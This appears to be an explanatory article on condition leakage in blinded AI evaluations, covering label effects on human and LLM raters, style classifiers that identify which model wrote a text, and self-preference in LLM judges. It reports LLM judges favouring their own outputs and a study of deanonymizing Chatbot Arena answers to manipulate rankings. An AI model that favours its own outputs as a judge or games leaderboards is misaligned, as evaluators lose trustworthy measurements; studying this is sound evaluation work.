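# Condition leakage and checks of blinding in AI model evaluations

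## What is condition leakage, and when does it spoil a blinded evaluation?

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by having a *rater*, either a person or a second language model (an LLM judge), read and score its outputs. They usually use the scores to compare, say, two models, or a model and a modified copy of it. A *condition* is the model or experimental treatment that produced an output. *Blinding* means keeping raters from knowing the condition behind each output, so that their hopes and suspicions about it cannot affect the score. *Condition leakage* is information in the material shown to raters that lets them work out the condition anyway. A *tell* is a particular feature that provides this information, such as an answer's length or a phrase one model uses often.

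Medicine has used blinding for much longer than AI evaluation has, and clinical trials may blind patients, doctors and the people who assess the results. The systematic review *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* separates bias in the conduct of a trial (performance bias) from bias in the interpretation of its outcomes (ascertainment bias). Only ascertainment bias matters for raters of AI outputs, because their beliefs about where a finished text came from can affect their scores but not the text. Blinding matters most when the outcome calls for subjective judgement, as scoring honesty or helpfulness does.

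Suppose a team wants to know whether steering makes a model more honest. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, in order to change its behaviour. The team puts 100 questions to the steered model and to an untouched copy, removes the models' names, shuffles the 200 answers and asks raters to score each for honesty from 1 to 10. But steering has also made the answers shorter, and many of them are repetitive. After twenty answers, an attentive rater has noticed that there are two kinds. The team will still describe its study as blinded, because nobody told the raters which model wrote each answer.

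Medical trials have the same problem. *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of LSD therapy with "double-blind" in its title, in which only one of the 18 patients who received LSD first mistook it for the placebo.

### How the condition gets out

The simplest leaks are explicit cues, such as a model's name, a file name or a line of metadata. Careful teams remove these. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two annotators scored 180 steered and unsteered answers without access to the model's identity, the steering strength or any record of the condition. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), researchers gave transcripts random codes and deleted formatting markers, turn counts and length metadata before psychiatrists read them.

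However, explicit cues can remain in less obvious places. The participants in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) rated answers from ten models with the names removed, but they had collected those answers themselves by submitting 62 questions to each model, so some may have remembered which model gave which answer. An LLM judge's prompt needs checking too. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), the judges were not told which model had written a response, but their prompt included an expected range of scores. The researchers found this in an audit and had the same responses scored again without the range.

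Incidental cues are by-products of the condition that appear in the text itself, like the repetition in the steered answers. In *Doctor AI?*, a pilot study of answers to older patients' questions, a clinician picked out the AI's answer to four questions out of five because of superfluous detail and language that clinicians do not typically use. Defects in the text can also reveal the condition. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) mixed transcripts from five machine interpreting systems with transcripts from human interpreters and concluded that the blind had probably failed in part. Raters could likely recognise the weaker systems by their disfluent and unintelligible passages, while the best systems' renderings of a prepared speech were much harder to tell from human work. Length adds to the problem because a longer response gives any verbal habit more chances to appear,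 as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes.

The remaining way the condition can leak is through the behaviour under study. If steering makes the model more honest, a rater who knows the purpose of the experiment can infer the condition from the honesty of the answers. Editing the answers to prevent this would also remove what the raters are meant to measure. Sometimes the intended behaviour also looks like damage from steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left concepts such as punctuation marks out of its human study, because successfully steering a model towards punctuation produces text that looks broken.

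These routes have close counterparts in clinical trials. Laferton, Vijapura and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of Perceived Treatment Assignment and Subsequent Expectancy Effects*, list the look and taste of a pill, its side effects, and the patient's own improvement as things that might lead a patient to guess their treatment. In their re-analysis of a depression trial, improvement predicted which patients believed at week six that they were on an active drug, and side effects did not. So we can't assume that leakage always comes from side effects.

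### Two ways a tell distorts a rating

A tell can affect a rating even if the rater gives no thought to where the answer came from. For example, raters may mark down a repetitive answer because it is tiresome to read. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranks models by users' votes, describes strong preferences for certain response lengths and formatting.

A tell can also affect scores through the rater's beliefs. The rater notices the repetition, concludes that the answer came from the steered model, and scores it according to their view of steered models. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines. The evaluators were formally blinded but could reliably predict which answers came from the AI. The researchers called this "de facto unblinding" and raised the possibility that a general distrust of AI advice had affected the scores.

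Blinding only guards against the effects of raters' beliefs about which condition produced an answer. Even under perfect blinding, a rater who has never heard of steering can still dislike repetition. That dislike should count if the team wants to know which answers people prefer to read, but it biases the result if the team asked about honesty.

The same feature can spoil a blinded evaluation by revealing which system wrote an answer or by swaying raters directly, and the ratings alone may not show which happened. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. They hid the vendors' names and displayed all answers identically. They also kept citations out of the primary analysis because cited sources might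 reveal the vendor or sway the physicians directly. The answers still differed in length, and each of the four systems won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. The physicians may have been rewarding length, but longer answers may also have contained more correct medicine, and splitting the results by length cannot separate the two effects.

### The chain from condition to rating

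The harm through belief runs along a chain:

condition → feature → belief → rating

In the direct harm, a feature affects the rating without the rater having to guess the condition. Different checks and remedies address different links between feature, guess and rating, and much confusion about blinding comes from expecting a check or remedy for one link to work on another.

| Link | Check | Remedy |
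|---|---|---|
| Condition → feature | Train a classifier to tell the conditions apart from the text | Remove names and metadata; use a matched control; normalize the outputs |
| Feature → belief | Guess test, which covers this link and the one above together | Withhold what the study compares and what it expects |
| Belief → rating | Label experiment: same text, different stated source | Use a strict rubric that leaves less room for general impressions |
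| Feature → rating | Compare ratings of long and short answers within one condition | Normalize the outputs; adjust statistically |

In a guess test, raters guess which condition produced each output, and evaluators compare the guesses with the truth. A matched control is a comparison condition that has the treatment's side effects without its intended effect. For example, in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the judge scores a steered answer alongside an untouched one and one from a model steered equally strongly in a random direction. Output normalization means rewriting all outputs into a common form before anyone rates them. Statistical adjustment leaves the outputs unchanged and estimates how much of a preference is associated with style. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, did this by adding differences in length and formatting as variables in the model that turns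 votes into rankings.

A text can contain features that reveal its condition without leading a rater to form any belief about that condition. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* reports that the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, against 50% by chance. A classifier's success therefore doesn't guarantee that human raters will notice anything. Only testing a particular LLM judge would show whether it performs more like the classifier or the researchers.

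Nor does a belief do damage merely by existing. Let *p* be the share of steered answers that raters believe to be steered, and *q* the share of untouched answers that they believe to be steered. Let *L* be the label effect, the change in a rating that this belief causes with the text held fixed. If *L* is the same for every answer and simply adds to the score, leakage shifts the measured gap between the conditions by

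(*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose raters suspect that 70 of the 100 steered answers and 30 of the 100 untouched ones were steered, and they take one point off each answer they suspect. The steered set loses 0.7 points on average and the untouched set loses 0.3. This shifts the comparison by 0.4 points against steering, enough to hide a real improvement of that size.

The shift vanishes if *L* is zero or if *p* equals *q*. Even if raters suspect many texts, the penalties cancel when suspicion falls equally on both sets. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, a paper on cough medicine trials, works through the same case with 200 hypothetical patients, where half of each group believe they are taking the drug. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong texts. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, eye specialists told chatbot answers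 from human ones better than chance, yet judged 40% of the human answers to be definitely written by AI.

Szigeti and colleagues simulated trials of a drug with no effect, in which patients expected more from the drug than from the placebo and correctly guessed their treatment 70% of the time. A conventional analysis found a statistically significant benefit in 78% of these trials, compared with 5% when the expectation was removed from the simulation. They chose their numbers to resemble trials of antidepressants and psychedelic microdosing, so the 78% does not predict the rate for ratings of AI outputs, where *L* could be much smaller.

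The additive formula is also a simplification. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, a numerical study of bias from patients' beliefs, found that bias was largest where blinding had broken down, but that a small bias could remain even when blinding was effective. For real trials, Laferton and colleagues cite analyses in which unblinded studies exaggerate effects by more than 30%, but *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* describes the evidence as mixed.

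*L* depends on the kind of outcome. When Szigeti and colleagues corrected a real microdosing trial for patients' guesses, the apparent benefits for mood and creativity lost their statistical significance. Scores on computerised cognitive tests hardly changed, possibly because they didn't depend on anyone's opinion. By the same reasoning, leakage should matter little when a program checks whether a sum is right, and much more when a rater judges whether an answer sounds honest.

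Leakage can spoil one finding of a study without spoiling another. Ding reported that the best machine systems rivalled human interpreters on a prepared speech but fell behind on a spontaneous interview. If raters were harsher on output they took for a machine's, their bias would, if anything, have understated the machines' performance on the prepared speech. But machine output was easier to recognise in the interview, so the same bias could have exaggerated the difference in results between the two kinds of speech.

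### Sorting outputs without naming their source

The rater's belief in the chain need not identify the condition. A rater can reliably sort answers into "the wordy one" and "the one that repeats itself" without knowing which came from the steered model. To identify the steered model, the rater must also know something about how steering changes answers. Laferton and colleagues make this point about side effects, which can shape a patient's guess only if the patient knows something about what the drug does.

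Automated tests also differ in whether they identify a model or only detect a difference between sources. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified all ten models behind random code names by comparing their answers with stored profiles of known models. Equality tests check only whether two sources differ, so they need no such profiles, and they can distinguish two hosts of the same model.

One reason grouping matters is that a guess test can miss it. Ten raters might each sort the 200 answers perfectly into two piles, one for each model. If five of them think the repetitive pile came from the steered model and five think it came from the untouched one, the first five score 100% on the guess test and the others score zero. Their pooled accuracy is 50%, which is also what ten raters who had noticed nothing would be expected to average.

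Penalties attached to the word "steered" would tend to cancel across those ten raters, but an impression attached to the pile would not. After a run of poor answers from "the one that repeats itself", all ten may expect the next short, repetitive answer to be poor too, and mark it down before considering what it says. Familiarity could work in a similar way. Feng and colleagues worried that physicians who use OpenEvidence might be habituated to its answers, and the tool's advantage was smaller among non-users, though it did not disappear. A physician could prefer a familiar kind of answer without thinking of the tool's name. But physicians who already liked that kind of answer may also have been more likely to sign up for the tool.

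Some designs make it harder for evaluators to group responses. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, evaluators compared a chatbot's answers with cardiologists' answers without being told that these were the two sources. The researchers also randomly reassigned the labels "Answer A" and "Answer B" for every question, so evaluators could not learn to favor a letter, though they could still learn to favor a style. The psychiatric study went further and never had one evaluator score both transcripts of a matched pair. This removes the side-by-side contrast, but an evaluator who reads enough transcripts may still begin to sort them.

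Checks on the consistency of ratings will not detect condition leakage. The "blinding audits" in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) found no drift with presentation order, identical decisions on repeated comparisons, and no preference for either side of the screen. A rater who correctly identified the source of every output and always favoured the same source could pass all of these audits.

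## Does suspecting the source change a rating?

Leakage through belief biases a comparison only if the label effect *L* is not zero. Researchers can measure *L* by showing raters the same text under different labels, so that any systematic difference in the scores comes from the label.

### The same text under different labels

Judgements of literary style have no answer key, so labels can easily influence them. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of the selected styles. Raters saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better matched the style. One group saw no information about who wrote each version, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels that presented GPT-4's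 text as the human one.

The raters were 556 people and 13 language models. In a second study, 14 language models judged their own and each other's texts. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's version.

| Raters | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 LLM judges, texts by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
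| 14 LLM judges, texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know the source, and the preference disappeared when they did. Source labels affected all 13 LLM judges in the first study more than they affected people on average, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

The last column, usually the headline figure, overstates the effect of leakage. A blinded rater who works out which text is which is effectively rating with correct labels, so the relevant comparison is between the "blind" and "correct labels" columns. From the first to the second, the AI's texts dropped 7.5 points among human raters, and 19.6 and 14.6 points in the two studies of LLM judges.

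The labels also contrasted a famous author with "AI-generated" text, so Queneau's reputation might have caused some of the effect. Haverals and Martin therefore retested the language models, first with the labels changed to an "award-winning AI" and an unnamed human, and then with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was about as large both times. They ran these checks only on language models, so Queneau's name may still explain part of the effect in humans.

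One of the 30 exercises was a lipogram, a text that must avoid a certain letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether a version followed the rule. The human version never broke it, and GPT-4's broke it nine times. LLM judges chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time under correct labels, but 63.9% of the time when the label said that a human had written it. People's preference for GPT-4's version instead fell from 38.7% to 18.2%, though only about 30 people judged the lipogram under each labelling. The previous section suggested that leakage should matter little when an outcome is easy to verify, but the lipogram suggests that this holds only if raters actually verify it.

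The LLM judges also wrote a short justification after each choice. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of justifications in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When it cited rule-following both times, it did so in favour of opposite texts in about 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity. So a sensible-sounding justification is poor evidence that the label had no influence, and a judge may apply a criterion differently to the two texts even when the rubric names it.

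People can be more sensitive to labels than LLM judges are. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), both scored the logical accuracy of comments, some of which contained fallacies. People gave scores 0.76 to 0.98 points higher when the label read "Human" or "Human+AI" than when it read "AI" or "AI+Human" or was missing. The language models' scores did not differ significantly between labels. People's scores also did not differ significantly between the "AI" label and no label, so the bias favored human authorship rather than penalizing AI. The two studies used different tasks and different models, so they don't show which difference explains the conflicting results. For now, a team that wants to know *L* for its own raters has to measure it on its own task.

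A filename can act as a label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave LLM judges identical documents whose filenames suggested different authors. In a preliminary run with one judge, a filename that named a chatbot lowered the score by 0.171 points compared with a neutral filename, and by 0.239 points compared with a human name. These effects are small, and the author used them to plan the main experiment. But evaluators can easily leave a filename in a judge's prompt by accident.

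### "Your own" and "another language model"

Most of these labels contrast a human with an AI, but many evaluations compare one AI system with another. An LLM judge may even score its own outputs alongside a competitor's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt tells the judge this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

The experiment was designed to exclude writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, rather than writing their own text. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every selection used sentences from the same list, no model's phrasing could reveal which selection was its own.

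The researchers paired one of each judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost the same without knowing the source. The judge then scored both selections under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The true source made no significant difference.

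All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.275 points for "own" and had no reliable penalty for "other", while GPT-5.5 had no bonus for "own" and took off 0.340 points for "other". The formula in the previous section leaves out these differences because it uses a single *L* for all judges.

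Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after having a separate model rewrite them in a common style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.244, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.116.

All of these experiments gave raters a source label, whereas raters in a leaky blinded study can only suspect the source. Chae and colleagues leave open whether a judge would react the same way to stylistic cues as to an explicit label. A suspicion probably changes ratings less than a label does, because the rater is less sure of it. None of the experiments labeled a text as "steered", so they don't show how much a rater would lower a rating for that.

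### When the rater helps to make the output

In the experiments so far, the material was finished before anyone rated it. People who chat with a model rate a conversation they helped produce, so their beliefs can affect the conversation as well as the rating. This is the performance bias that medical researchers worry about in trials.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first saw a web page introducing the model. The page described a stronger model than the assigned one for a third of them, described a weaker one for another third, and was accurate for the rest. Everyone then worked with the model on an image, a message to a prospective employer and a set of funny acronyms.

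Before they used the model, the people given the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those given the unflattering one, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. The gap for usefulness and ease of use was smaller, at 0.43 standard deviations. Using the model narrowed both gaps but did not close them. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, and the description had no significant effect on it.

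The description changed how people worked on the acronym task. People given the flattering description sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers stayed closer to the model's own wording. The two groups therefore had different conversations to rate, so the study does not strictly isolate the effect of the label.

The paper's title goes further and suggests that people rate the description instead of the model. Its main evidence is that the change in people's impressions over the session tracked whether the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales) and did not track the quality of their work (−0.01 and 0.11, neither significant). This evidence calls for caution because people reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, and two reports from the same person tend to agree. GPT-5 scored the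 quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.30. That was no worse than the human raters' agreement with each other, but scores that noisy could easily hide a real link between quality and impressions. The analysis also explains changes in impressions, so it does not directly compare how description and quality influenced the final rating. The firmer result is that the gap between the groups remained after three tasks, so using the model did not erase the effect of what people had read on one web page.

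### Physicians who rated AI answers with and without blinding

Knowing the source does not change ratings in every study. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) had five physicians rate answers from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence to difficult questions about their own patients. In the unblinded stage, the physicians put the questions to the models themselves. In the blinded stage, researchers obtained the answers, and the physicians rated them without knowing their source. Each stage produced 75 ratings of AI answers, with a median of 4.0 out of 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly between stages (*p* = 0.90).

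This is evidence against a large label effect among these physicians, but the two stages differed in much more than blinding. They used different clinical questions, and different people prompted the models. In the first stage, a physician could ask up to ten questions per case until satisfied. The researchers also edited the blinded answers to a common layout, length and language style, but left the unblinded answers as the models wrote them. Any of these differences could have offset a label effect or been mistaken for one.

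The study was also small. By its own power calculation, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was between 0.26 and 0.52 points, depending on how much the ratings varied. Satisfaction also seemed to depend little on the quality of the answers, since the physicians were no less satisfied even though 65% of GPT-o1's citations did not exist. But the scale did pick up some differences. In the blinded stage, physicians rated answers written by humans significantly higher for reliability, clarity and new information.

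The blinding also hid little. The physicians knew that one of the four answers to each question came from a human, so they could assume a 75% chance that any given answer came from an AI. In the unblinded stage it was 100%. If a belief held with 75% confidence has three-quarters of the effect of certainty, even a label effect of a full point would have separated the two stages by only 0.25 points, just below the smallest difference the researchers expected to detect. The researchers also reported no guess test, so we don't know whether the physicians recognised the AI answers anyway.

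Another result suggests that even raters who dislike AI writing may not mark it down. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with an LLM's paraphrases, without labels. Most suspected one text of being the LLM's, though they were not very sure. Participants were generally negative about LLM writing in discussion afterwards, but their ratings favoured the LLM's versions for clarity and excitement. Their dislike may have had no effect, or the LLM's versions might have scored even higher without it. The researchers would have needed to vary the label to tell which was true.

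### LLM judges that see no label

A model that judges its own outputs might recognise them without any label. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. *Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

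This fits the chain from feature to belief to rating, but there are other explanations. A judge may give high scores to text that is predictable to it, as its own text usually is. The text would then affect the rating directly, without any guess about the source. A model may also rate its own answer higher because the answer is better.

The blind part of the experiment by Chae and colleagues shows how much this last possibility can matter. Each model had recognisable habits in choosing story ingredients, and a simple classifier identified the model behind 50.7% of selections, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models'. But the judges largely agreed about which models had chosen well. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the widest margin, 1.09 points, and nearly every other judge ranked them highly too. After the researchers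 adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. However, a list of ingredients contains none of a model's own prose, so a judge might still favour its own writing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at a different confound, the judge's uncertainty about which answer is right. If a model gets a maths problem wrong and then picks its own answer over another model's right one, that looks like self-preference. But a model that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and may have picked the wrong one whoever wrote it. Earlier studies had checked that the judge's answer was worse, but had not allowed for this uncertainty.

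Their baseline swaps the judge's wrong answer for a wrong answer by some other model, and keeps the right answer it competes against. Self-preference is then

P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the experiments of four earlier papers, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. They also reran the 2024 paper's test on news summaries. On one set, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summary 49.2% of the time, but picked other models' inferior summaries about 18 percentage points more often. That set contained only 59 such summaries, and the rerun did not retest the link between recognition and preference.

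There are also some large exceptions to the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. Because a model that has learned a falsehood might both write it and approve of it without recognising the answer as its own, Roytburg and colleagues also compared the judge's answers only with answers that made the same mistake. The results were similar, though less precise.

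Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other language models had rated as roughly equal in quality. They measured self-preference as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 0.307, because it chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, meaning it favoured other models' answers over its own. Eight judges had positive values, nine had negative values and three were close to zero. The 20 values average less than 0.02, so reporting only the average would hide nearly all of the bias.

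Yang and colleagues say that their baseline also removes a judge's general style preferences, but it can't remove them completely because it averages over many other models' answers. If a judge likes long answers and also writes unusually long ones, its preference for length still counts as self-preference. This is a fair reason not to use the judge on its own outputs, but it doesn't show that the judge recognised them.

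*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, this bias shrank by about 8%, although they had expected it to grow. This seems to conflict with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but Chae's prompt told the judge outright that a selection was its own, whereas a judge that sees a model's name must also recognise the name as its own.

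If recognition were the main cause of the bias in the medical study, naming the models should have strengthened it. The result fits better with judges favouring the kind of answer they tend to write. Hiding the names does little to reduce that preference, and rewriting the answers to disguise their source would help only if it also removed the features the judge favours. A judge with this preference could do no better than chance on a guess test and still favour its own answers.

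## How do wording, formatting and length give away the model?

A model's writing habits remain in its answers after its name is deleted. Researchers measure how much those habits reveal by training a classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote a text. If the classifier beats chance on texts it was not trained on, those texts carry information about their source.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* applied this test to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave all five the same prompts and collected 11,000 answers from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They built a classifier by adding a layer to a text embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The added layer uses those numbers to choose among the five models. They trained the classifier to identify which model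 wrote an answer from its first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). It was correct on 97.1% of the test answers, the accuracy mentioned in the first section.

The classifier could still identify the models when the prompts changed. The researchers trained it on answers from four small open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to one collection of prompts and tested it on their answers to another. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

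### Which features carry the signal

To find out which features give away the model, the researchers altered the answers to remove some features and keep others, then trained a new classifier on the altered text. To test length and formatting, they instead added an instruction to the prompt, and they ran these two tests only on the open models.

| What the classifier read | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open models (chance 25%) |
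|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Answers limited to one paragraph of 100 words | – | 93.0% |
| Answers in plain text, without formatting | – | 91.4% |
| Words only, no punctuation or symbols | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting only, every word hidden | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% | 92.2% |
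| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar, layout and any opening phrase, yet accuracy stayed at 88.9%. Much of the signal therefore lies in which words a model uses and how often. Some of these are stock phrases, such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and "overall" or Claude's "according to" and "based on". Others are common words whose frequency readers are unlikely to notice. Claude, for example, used "the", "and" and "of" much less often than the other four models. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs still reached 85.5%. Individual letters reveal little. Accuracy was 39.1% when they were scrambled, and answer length, which scrambling preserves, may account for part of that.

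The pattern of headings, bold type, lists and code blocks was enough to identify the chat model 73.1% of the time. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude used plain lists. But telling the open models to write plain text lowered accuracy by only about five points, because the wording also identifies the model and formatting is rarely necessary. A classifier that saw only the first token of an answer was right about half the time, so a rater may have a clue before finishing the first sentence, and the rest of the answer contains many more.

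The results for rewritten text are harder to interpret. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased or translated the answers, accuracy fell only to about 91% or 92%, and the researchers conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording. Translation into Chinese replaces all the English vocabulary, so the classifier must rely partly on something else. But besides the meaning, a faithful translation keeps the answer's selection of points, their order, the amount of detail and often the layout. A one-paragraph summary removes most of that, and accuracy on summaries was much lower. The researchers also trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so the high figures don't show that a reader who knew a model's original style would still recognise it after a paraphrase.

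Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well a classifier could identify which model wrote an answer as they removed more cues. They used answers from one model in each of eight families, so chance was 12.5%. The classifier, which combined several kinds of feature, was right 81.4% of the time before any cues were removed. Its accuracy fell to 76.1% when they cut words from the beginning and end of each answer, to 71.9% when they also removed formatting and layout, and to 67.0% when they also removed capitals, punctuation and symbols. When a language model paraphrased the whole answer before they removed all these cues, accuracy was still 55.9%.

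Wording matters more in their comparison of feature types than in the earlier paper. On the raw answers, words and short strings of characters gave 80.1%, embeddings meant to capture meaning gave 66.0%, and statistics of layout, length, punctuation and repetition gave 52.4%. After the stripping, without paraphrasing, wording still gave 67.8% and the layout group only 25.6%. The layout group contains the features that a careful team thinks of first, but they are the easiest to remove and the least informative.

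### Length and the anonymous leaderboard

A reply's length can help give away the model, and people can notice it without reading the text. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers before learning which models wrote them. For each of seven well-known models, word count alone was enough to tell whether the model had written a reply 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using more of the text raised accuracy above 95%.

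The leaderboard's anonymity was therefore weak against anyone determined to break it. The researchers reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings this way. Ordinary voters, by contrast, are looking for the better answer and have no reason to build a tool that identifies the model that wrote it.

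### Tells outside the prose

A system's references can identify it even when its wording doesn't. In the comparison of clinical tools by Feng and colleagues, two-thirds of the physicians were to see only the text of the answers, and one-third the text with its citations. The researchers relied mainly on the text-only version, partly because a system's citation style and choice of sources might reveal the vendor. Results were broadly similar in both versions. This gives some reassurance that the citations didn't distort the results, but the physicians who saw only text may still have had other ways to recognise a system.

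Answer length distinguished GPT-5.5 from the other three systems. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, while the other three wrote answers of similar length to one another. The physicians didn't know which systems were in the study, so they could not easily have identified GPT-5.5 from a short answer. They could still have learned that the short answers tended to come from the same system, but they had few chances to, because each physician saw at most 18 questions, with a random pair of systems each time.

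### Close relatives and constrained tasks

The figures for five rival chatbots overstate the leakage to expect in the many evaluations that compare a model with its predecessor or with a modified copy of itself. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier trained on four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, named the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When only two sizes were compared, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the hardest pair to 85.5% for the easiest, against 50% by chance. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier named the right model family for 80.4% of texts but the right individual model for only 49.6%. Changing how a model samples its words left even less of a trace. A classifier could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

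Models with shared ancestry can still produce distinguishable text. A classifier told a small Qwen model from the raw text predictor it was trained from 96.8% of the time. Modarres and colleagues compared large models with smaller ones distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs. The classifier told the two models apart 74.6% of the time for one Llama pair and 99.6% of the time for a Mistral pair.

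Fine-tuning data can affect how easily models are told apart more than the choice of base model does. *Idiosyncrasies* fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. It then fine-tuned one copy of a single base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. This complicates any study that fine-tunes a model to have some trait and compares it with a control. If different authors wrote the two sets of training examples, the outputs may differ in style even on questions where the trait never comes up.

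The size of a modification also affects how easily it can be detected. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems using LoRA, a method that stores what the model has learned as a separate adjustment to its weights, so they could apply the adjustment at any strength from zero to full. The stronger the adjustment, the more easily a classifier told the adjusted model from the original. Adjacent strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier mostly performed close to chance. A study that compares an unmodified model with the most heavily modified version is therefore likely to have more leakage than one that compares two moderately modified versions.

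How easily a classifier can identify the model also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained their eight-model classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It was right 95.3% of the time on arguments and advice, 87.8% on creative writing and 84.7% on explanations, but 35.9% on rewriting a given text and 39.4% on combining given sources. A model that must work from supplied material has less freedom to choose its points and words. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing text to its model, adds that the surrounding prompt and the sampling settings also affect attribution. A team that wants to know how much its outputs leak should therefore train a classifier on them rather than rely on a figure from another study.

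### How well language models identify one another

LLM judges don't normally receive thousands of labelled examples, so a trained classifier is a poor stand-in for them. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (EMNLP, 2025) instead asked nine models from five families to read one another's answers and choose the family most likely to have produced each. The models could also choose "cannot identify".

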